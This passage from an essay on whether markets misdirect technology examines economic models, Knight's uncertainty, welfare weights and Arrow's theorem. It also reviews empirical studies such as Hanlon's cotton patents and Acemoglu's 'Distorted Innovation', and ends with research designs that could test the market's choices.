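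Economists also disagree about how AI will affect the direction of research. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) find in *Bridging Distant Ideas* that handing more research tasks to AI can at first encourage companies to attempt radical inventions, because AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas. Beyond some point, they find, it pushes companies back to small improvements, because rivals with AI will soon overtake any big success. Gans, whose models they discuss, found the reverse order, in which modest AI makes it easier to work on familiar subjects and only very capable AI leads researchers to explore new ones.

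These economists' algebra is correct, but they disagree about how the world works. Their assumptions determine how markets go wrong in each model, so citing just one model cannot show that real markets go wrong in that way.

### A theory without founders

In 1968 the economist William Baumol complained that the entrepreneur had "virtually disappeared from the theoretical literature". Kirzner, who quoted the remark, thought this was because economists treat decisions as calculations, in which a person with known goals and means looks for the best choice. If everyone already knows what is possible, finding the best choice takes only calculation, which leaves nothing for an entrepreneur to notice.

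Models of the direction of technology start with a full list of open problems. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers know what every problem is worth before they choose one. A founder of the kind Thiel admires claims that the list leaves out something valuable that nobody else believes in. These models can't be used to test that claim because they assume the list is complete.

In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people reveal information by ignoring the crowd. In Acemoglu's model of diversity, researchers may hold different beliefs about which technology will succeed. Such models can show why a society might want people who back an unpopular option. But the economist specifies the options in advance, such as A and B or petrol and electric, so the models explain little about someone who thinks of a new one.

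A theory that leaves founders out can't support the case for letting them direct technology either. The gap also affects the case for the state because, as Kirzner pointed out, central planners too need somebody to notice the best course of action before they can follow it.

### When nobody knows the odds

The models also give each project a probability of success. Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that the outcomes of business decisions often can't be given such a probability. He used "risk" for cases where we can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them from many similar cases, as with fire insurance. Cases too unusual for either method involve what he called "uncertainty". People can insure against risk, so he thought profit was mainly a reward for taking responsibility under uncertainty.

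Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. With a 2% chance of success, the average result is a gain of $10 million. With a 0.5% chance, it is a loss of $5 million. If the project is the first of its kind, nobody may be able to say which chance is closer to the truth. One rule economists have proposed for such cases is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule would reject nearly every start-up, while a rule based only on the best outcome would fund nearly all of them. How cautious to be depends on values as much as on facts.

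Knight's argument gives founders some support. If no one can calculate the odds, it makes sense to let people who trust their own judgement act on it, provided that they and their investors bear the consequences. That condition is not met when other people bear the consequences. In the earlier example of a dangerous AI, a year of life was already worth six times a year's consumption, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction meant that people should stop once it was worth ten times. If the risk is 2%, the limit falls to five, so they should never start. If it is 0.1%, the limit rises to 100. The formula is the same in each case, but nobody has enough experience of extinction to know which risk to put into it.

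### Whose gains count?

Even when all the facts are known, economic theory cannot establish whether a change is good without a value judgment. Suppose a new technology adds $120 million to the incomes of a rich group and takes $100 million from a poor one. Total income rises by $20 million, so someone who judges by total income will approve.

That person has already chosen equal welfare weights, so that a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. A common alternative is to assume that doubling someone's income does the same amount of good however rich they are. An extra dollar then does half as much good for someone with twice the income. If people in the rich group earn four times as much as those in the poor group, the poor group's $100 million loss counts as $400 million against the rich group's $120 million gain. The technology would fail this test even if the rich group earned only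 25% more than the poor group.

The technology fails the Pareto test because somebody loses. The test is so strict that, as the forum post *Fake Explanations in Modern Science* remarks, even saving the world at the expense of Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*, would fail it. Economists therefore often ask whether the winners could compensate the losers. Here they could, since if the rich group paid the poor group $110 million, both would be $10 million better off. But if nobody pays, the poor group is still $100 million worse off. And if more than a sixth of the money were lost in the transfer, the rich group couldn't fully compensate the poor group even by giving up its whole gain.

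One alternative to choosing weights is to ask people to rank the options and then combine their rankings. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow proved that no method of doing this can meet four reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. The method must produce a consistent group ranking whatever people's opinions are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the method must rank it higher. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one person's ranking may always decide the result.

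Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose three people are choosing whether to race ahead with AI, slow down or stop. Ann ranks them in that order. Ben prefers slowing down, then stopping, then racing. Carol prefers stopping, then racing, then slowing down, perhaps because she thinks a half-hearted slowdown would help foreign rivals. Racing beats slowing down by two votes to one, slowing down beats stopping, and stopping beats racing. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome. If the group first votes between racing and slowing down and then puts the winner against stopping, it will stop. If it first votes between slowing down and stopping and then puts the winner against racing, it will race.

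Despite the theorem, majority voting gives a consistent answer if everyone has a favourite speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. That answer is the middle person's favourite. Letting one founder decide also produces a consistent ranking, but only by breaking the theorem's condition against a dictator, so the theorem doesn't support letting founders decide.

### What the scores leave out

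Welfare economics usually judges a technology by how well it gives people what they want. This is difficult when the technology changes what they want. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $10 a month to keep a new social app out of their town. It arrives anyway, they and their friends come to rely on it, and a year later each would pay $20 a month not to lose it. The app costs them $10,000 a month by their earlier preferences and is worth $20,000 a month by their later ones. An economist can calculate both figures but has no theorem for choosing between them. Knight complained in 1923 that economic activity creates wants as well as satisfying them, so we can't judge an economy just by how well it satisfies them.

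A theory that scores outcomes also leaves out who had the right to decide. Suppose a founder and an elected parliament would both release the same AI model on the same day, with the same safeguards. The theory gives both decisions the same score, though many people think only parliament may make that choice for everyone. An economist could raise the score of parliament's decision to reflect the satisfaction people get from having a say, but that treats the right to decide as a preference that a large enough payment could outweigh. Better estimates of outcomes therefore can't refute the argument that founders lack the legitimacy to decide.

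### The economists' reply

Most economists know this, and they usually answer that people who argue without models make the same assumptions without noticing. Someone who says that too many start-ups are chasing AI has assumed that another start-up adds little to what the others would achieve. Someone who says that a technology is good for the country because it raises national income has chosen equal welfare weights. Building a model requires economists to write these assumptions down, so a critic can see which one to attack and how much of the conclusion depends on it.

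This is a good reply, and the disagreement over the direction of research supports it. Without the algebra, crowding into popular areas and racing for easy projects sound like the same complaint about greedy companies, and a government might try to fix both with one policy.

An explicit assumption can still be unreasonable. Economists often choose assumptions partly to keep the mathematics manageable, and readers may remember a precise figure such as 38% after forgetting the assumptions behind it. Things that are hard to write as equations, such as a founder's originality or a citizen's right to a say, tend to be left out of the discussion. The assumptions about how research works are easier to test, because somebody could in principle count how often a second team succeeds where the first one failed.

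## What data can and cannot test

Economists have collected a good deal of data on the direction of technology, mostly to find out whether incentives change it. They have found, for example, that inventors work on different things when a material becomes scarce or workers become expensive. But the case for steering also requires that the market's direction be worse than an available alternative, which far fewer studies have tested. Hemous and Olsen, in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, call it "increasingly evident" that direction responds to incentives, and discuss separately whether that direction is efficient.

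If a tax on petrol doubles the number of patents for electric cars, we know that the tax affects inventors, but not whether there were too few such patents before the tax or there are too many now.

### Cotton, wages and fuel

In 1860 Britain's mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the American South. The Civil War began the next year, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and the mills turned to India, whose cotton was harder to clean and prepare for spinning. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used British patent records to see how inventors reacted. The war's causes had nothing to do with British machinery, so the cotton shortage probably caused any change in patents.

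Hanlon chose three kinds of machine that dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds, machines that open up and clean the fibres, and carding machines, which remove dirt. He compared them with 19 other kinds of machine for preparing and spinning. Before the war, the three kinds accounted for 4–6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war and was back to 6% by 1867. To check whether the rise could be due to chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three kinds of machine out of 22. Almost no other combination showed such a large increase.

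Judging by cotton prices, the new machines seem to have worked. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as we would expect when its supply to mills suddenly grew. From late 1862 its relative price recovered even though it was still abundant, presumably because mills could now make better use of it. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant, but inventors paid them little attention and their relative prices stayed low.

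None of this shows that inventors were wrong to neglect Indian cotton before the war. There is a strong argument that they were, because enslaved people grew the American cotton and its price left out the harm to them. But that argument comes from history and ethics, and would be just as strong if patenting had never changed.

Other emergencies have had similar effects. In *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Clancy describes a jump in the share of American patent applications about remote work after the pandemic began. Clancy also describes suggestive evidence of a turn to saving energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

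Wages also affect what people invent, though this is harder to study because machines affect wages too. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, addressed this by using wages in the countries where a machine maker's customers are. Suppose a Swiss company sells half its machines in Germany and half in Japan, and low-skilled wages rise by 4% in Germany but not in Japan. The low-skilled wages its customers pay have then risen by 2% on average, whatever is happening in Switzerland.

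They calculated averages like this for 3,236 firms, inferring where each firm sold from the countries where it had previously taken out patents. Between 1997 and 2011, a 1% rise in low-skilled wages led to 2–5% more automation patents two years later. The same firms' other machinery patents did not respond, which makes it less likely that automation patents rose just because the firms were doing well. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003–2005 provide a further check. The reforms made low-skilled labour cheaper, and automation patents then fell among foreign firms that depended more on German customers.

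The study's evidence that the correlation is causal is good but not perfect. Something else that made automation more attractive could have changed in the same countries at the same time as low-skilled wages. The researchers control for high-skilled wages and for events in each firm's home country, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations.

Hémous and colleagues adapted this method from *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), a study of cars by Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. It found that higher fuel prices push carmakers from dirty technology toward clean. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* reanalysed the data for 3,412 firms in 58 countries from 1986 to 2005. Using five-year periods, he found that a 1% rise in fuel prices eventually reduced the ratio of dirty to clean patents by about 1.9%. With ten-year periods, the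 estimated reduction was 1.2%, but this was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### How Acemoglu gets from patents to "too much automation"

*Distorted Innovation* is the most ambitious attempt to use evidence like this to measure how far the market misdirects technology. Acemoglu has to add a lot to the data to make this calculation for automation.

He starts with ageing, which gives companies more reason to automate because it leaves fewer young workers for manual jobs. Across 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, a 1% increase in the ratio of older to younger workers eventually raised automation patents, relative to other patents, by 1.14%. From the same regression, he estimates path dependence at 0.23 and the ease of substituting between technologies at 1.69. Both numbers measure how strongly research responds to an incentive, regardless of whether the incentive is good.

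To say that there is too much automation, he also needs to know how much harm it does to people who don't decide on it. Studies of workers who lose their jobs find that their wages fall by about 15%. Acemoglu treats the whole 15% as a cost to society that employers ignore, and combines it with an estimate of how many jobs robots eliminate. The result is an externality of 0.07, which means that 1% more automation technology does as much harm as a 0.07% fall in consumption. He then applies his formula for how far the market departs from the ideal. Because he assumes equal markups, it reduces to:

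ideal ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − harm) raised to the power *s* ÷ (1 − *d* × *s*)

With his values for substitution (*s*) and path dependence (*d*), this is 0.93 raised to the power 2.76, or 0.82. So the ideal ratio of automation to other technology is 18% below the market's, and moving to it would be worth about 1% of consumption. If he halves the assumed loss to workers, the ideal ratio is only 9% below the market's and the gain falls to 0.2%.

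| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | 0.23 | Estimated from patents and ageing |
| Ease of substitution | 1.69 | Estimated from patents and ageing, given the model |
| Markups | Equal for both technologies | Assumed |
| Wage loss after losing a job | 15% | Estimated in other studies |
| All of that loss is a social cost | Yes | Assumed |
| Harm from automation | 0.07 | Calculated from the wage loss and an estimate for robots |
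| Ideal ratio compared with the market's | 18% lower | Calculated from the model |

This is partly calibration, which means filling in a model's numbers from outside estimates instead of testing the model as a whole. The regression could not have shown whether the market was right or wrong, because if the harm were zero, the formula would give exactly 1 whatever the other two numbers were. The regression only determines how much the model magnifies a harm that Acemoglu gets from somewhere else. That magnification varies a lot between versions of the regression. With the same harm, other versions put the ideal ratio as much as 66% below the market's.

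The wage loss doesn't by itself show that the company chose the wrong technology. Acemoglu counts it as a social cost because he assumes that employers had been paying workers more than their time was worth. But suppose a worker earned $30 an hour and can earn only $25.50 elsewhere after a machine replaces her. She may have earned the extra $4.50 because she knew that factory's equipment well. In that case, the company loses her knowledge when it replaces her, so it already has a reason to take that loss into account. The lower wage still hurts her just as much.

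There also seems to be a mistake in the units. The *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* give the calculation behind the 0.07:

0.15 × (1 ÷ 0.63) × 0.39 × 0.73 ≈ 0.07

The 0.15 is the wage loss, 0.63 is the fraction of Americans with jobs, and 0.73 is the number of robots per thousand workers. The 0.39 is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers on employment, which *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) reports in percentage points. As a fraction, it is 0.0039. With 0.0039, the harm is about 0.0007, the ideal ratio is only 0.2% below the market's, and the gain from reaching it is close to zero.

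The published figure also implies that doubling the number of robots would reduce employment by about a quarter. In fact, the number of robots in America and western Europe roughly quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this lowered the share of Americans with jobs by 0.39 percentage points in the average area.

The 18% is not good evidence that companies automate too much. That doesn't prove the market gets automation right, because industrial robots are only a small part of automation and a broader measure might show much more harm.

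### Cures and carbon

For health care, Acemoglu compares preventing disease with curing it. He estimates from company accounts that preventive products sell for 46% more than an extra unit costs to make, and cures for 170% more. In his model, that difference alone would make the ideal ratio of cures to prevention half the market ratio. The regression lowers it slightly, to 43% of the market ratio, and he estimates that moving to the ideal would bring a gain of 5–6% of health care consumption.

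Acemoglu's regression measures how the number of medical articles on each of 279 diseases responds to the harm the disease does in each country. It doesn't compare cures with prevention, because he had no detailed data on research sorted that way. How easily researchers move from one disease to another may tell us little about how easily they would move from drugs to vaccines.

He also compared how much health 71 new technologies delivered per dollar, ignoring markups. The preventive ones delivered about 60% more. On this basis, the ideal ratio is 58% of the market's, so research would have to change less, but the gain is about three times as large, at 17–18%. Both methods point toward more prevention, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimated size of the problem depends heavily on the method.

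For energy, he uses the car patents and an estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage. Only 14% of that damage falls on the United States. If he counts only American damage, the harm is 0.13, the ideal ratio of dirty to clean technology is 56% lower than the market's, and the gain is about 3%. The regression matters more here than in health care, because without it the ideal ratio would be only 13% lower than the market's.

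If he counts the damage to everyone, the harm rises to 0.94 and the ideal is to stop almost all development of dirty technology. His method of calculating the gain then breaks down. Taken literally, it implies a gain equivalent to an almost millionfold rise in consumption. Whether an American policy should count harm to foreigners is a question about welfare weights, which economists cannot answer with patent data.

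Acemoglu asks readers to treat all these results with "ample caution". The energy result is the most convincing of the three, because climate scientists have independent evidence that carbon emissions do harm. For automation, the evidence of harm depends on how we interpret a fall in wages.

### Why the evidence is so hard to get

The main obstacle is that technologies nobody built leave no data. To judge whether the market chose badly, we need to know what would have happened under a different choice. The 71 medical technologies Acemoglu studied all exist, so they provide no data on the vaccines that nobody tried to develop. The studies of founders' deaths had a similar problem.

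Patents are also a poor measure of value. At the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, only 11.1% of all the inventions on show and 29.8% of those in manufacturing machinery had patents, according to research by Petra Moser that Hanlon (2013) cites in an earlier draft. Patenting in Britain became much cheaper the next year, so the share of inventions with patents was probably higher in the 1860s. Today, AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, and a count of their patents would miss these methods.

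Patents vary enormously in importance. Hanlon therefore looked separately at patents whose owners had paid an expensive renewal fee after three years, which fewer than 18% did. This is a sensible way to exclude worthless inventions, but it measures a patent's value to its owner. If an engine that pollutes a river earns the same profit as one that doesn't, their owners will be equally willing to pay the fee.

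General-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, are too few to compare statistically. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey and two colleagues, lists only 24 since people began farming. Suppose governments had steered four of these and three turned out well. Even if steering made no difference and each technology had an even chance of turning out well, at least three of the four would turn out well 31% of the time.

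Most studies also need a control group of people or places that the change did not affect, but effects tend to spread. Suppose robots eliminate 50 jobs in one town, while the cheaper goods they make create 20 jobs in another. The difference between the towns is 70 jobs, although the country has lost only 30. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to adjust for such spillovers. This reduced their estimate of how much one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate, from 0.39 to about 0.2 percentage points. A control group will be harder to find for AI, because companies usually release a new model in most of the world at once.

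Results about robots may not apply to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer independently. Industrial robots do manual work such as welding and assembly, and 38% of them are in the car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo found job losses from robots but no similar losses from other information technology. Hémous and colleagues found that higher wages for high-skilled workers led to fewer automation patents, probably because factories need skilled people to work with the machines. If AI agents can replace some of those people, higher wages for skilled workers may encourage automation instead. The researchers want more work on this question, according to AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*.

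### Better experiments or better models?

In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer complained that researchers try many versions of a regression and publish the one they like. He imagined a farmer who finds that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and credits their droppings, while another farmer credits the shade from the same data. More data from the same fields won't show who is right, because the birds and the shade always come together. Leamer wanted researchers to show how far their conclusions change under different reasonable assumptions. Acemoglu does some of this with his alternative estimates for automation.

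Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010) that the best solution was better research design. A farmer can test the effect of bird droppings by spreading them on some randomly chosen fields and not on others. When economists can't run an experiment, they can look for an event that works like one, as Hanlon did with the blockade.

*Causal Claims in Economics* (Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer, 2025) used a language model to extract the claims in more than 44,000 working papers. The share of claims that rested on experiments or similar designs rose from about 4% in 1990 to nearly 28% in 2020. The rest relied on other methods, such as theory, calibration or plain correlation. That isn't necessarily a fault, because some important questions are hard to study with experiments.

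*Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics* (Nevo and Whinston, 2010) argues that when two companies propose a merger unlike any before it, regulators need a model of how the companies compete to predict what will happen to prices. Predicting the effects of a direction of technology that nobody has taken also requires a model. Without one, nobody can say whether the market chose well or badly.

Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, argues in *Economics Rules* (2015) that economists have many models because each suits different circumstances, and that their skill lies in choosing among them. To choose, he advises checking the assumptions on which a model's conclusion depends. This advice is useful for the direction of technology, where economists' models give different answers about whether researchers should spread out or work together. Nobody can observe the ideal mix of technologies, but researchers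 can check, for example, whether workers who lost their jobs had been earning more than they produced.

### Studies that could narrow the gap

Economists can sometimes test the market's choices fairly directly, as they have with cancer research. Companies usually apply for a patent before they begin clinical trials, so a long trial leaves them fewer years to sell the drug without competition. Trials of treatments for early-stage cancer take longer because the patients live longer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies ran fewer trials for cancers that patients survive for longer. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials and disappeared for blood cancers, where regulators often accept quicker measures of success than survival.

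Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because companies underinvested in treatments that need long trials. The figure is rough, since it depends on what the missing trials would have found. But it is much better evidence that research went in a bad direction than a count of patents, because the length of a trial has little to do with how much patients need the treatment, and because the researchers measured the harm in years of life instead of profit.

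Lotteries for research money could produce similar evidence on other subjects. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one to award some of its grants among applications that meet its standard. Suppose a funder receives more good proposals than it can fund, some for software that helps nurses do more and some for software that does part of their work without them. It could draw lots within each group, follow all the applicants for ten years, and compare winners with losers to estimate what the grants added in each group. A lottery would cover all the acceptable applicants, whereas the Air Force study could compare only firms close to a cutoff.

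The funder would have to decide in advance what to measure, such as patients' health, nurses' pay and how many nurses leave. Otherwise it could choose whichever measure made its preferred technology look best, which is what Leamer complained about.

A lottery measures common results much better than rare ones. If 10% of projects succeed in one group and 15% in another, a funder needs about 680 projects in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the success rates are 1% and 1.5%, it needs about 7,700 in each group. This is a serious limitation when a few breakthroughs account for most of the value.

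Governments could also introduce a new rule at different times in different places, preferably in random order. Mexico did this in 1998 with a programme that paid poor families to send their children to school and take them to clinics. Of the 506 villages in the study, 320 got the programme first and the other 186 about a year and a half later, so researchers could compare them in the meantime. American states could do the same with, for example, a rule that gives workers a say in how their employers use AI.

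This would show how the rule affects the use of AI, but not necessarily its invention, since a software company usually develops one product for the whole country. To study invention, researchers could use Hémous and colleagues' method and compare companies that sell mostly in the early states with those that sell mostly in the late ones. Companies may also change their plans as soon as a government announces a rule, so researchers would need records from before the announcement.

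Funders and companies could keep records of the projects they reject, including the reasons and the expected benefits. If another company or country later builds one of these projects, researchers could check whether the rejection was a mistake. The records would not include ideas that nobody proposed.

None of these methods suits a technology that could do irreversible harm everywhere. A government can't release a dangerous AI model's weights in half the country and keep the other half as a control group, because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere.
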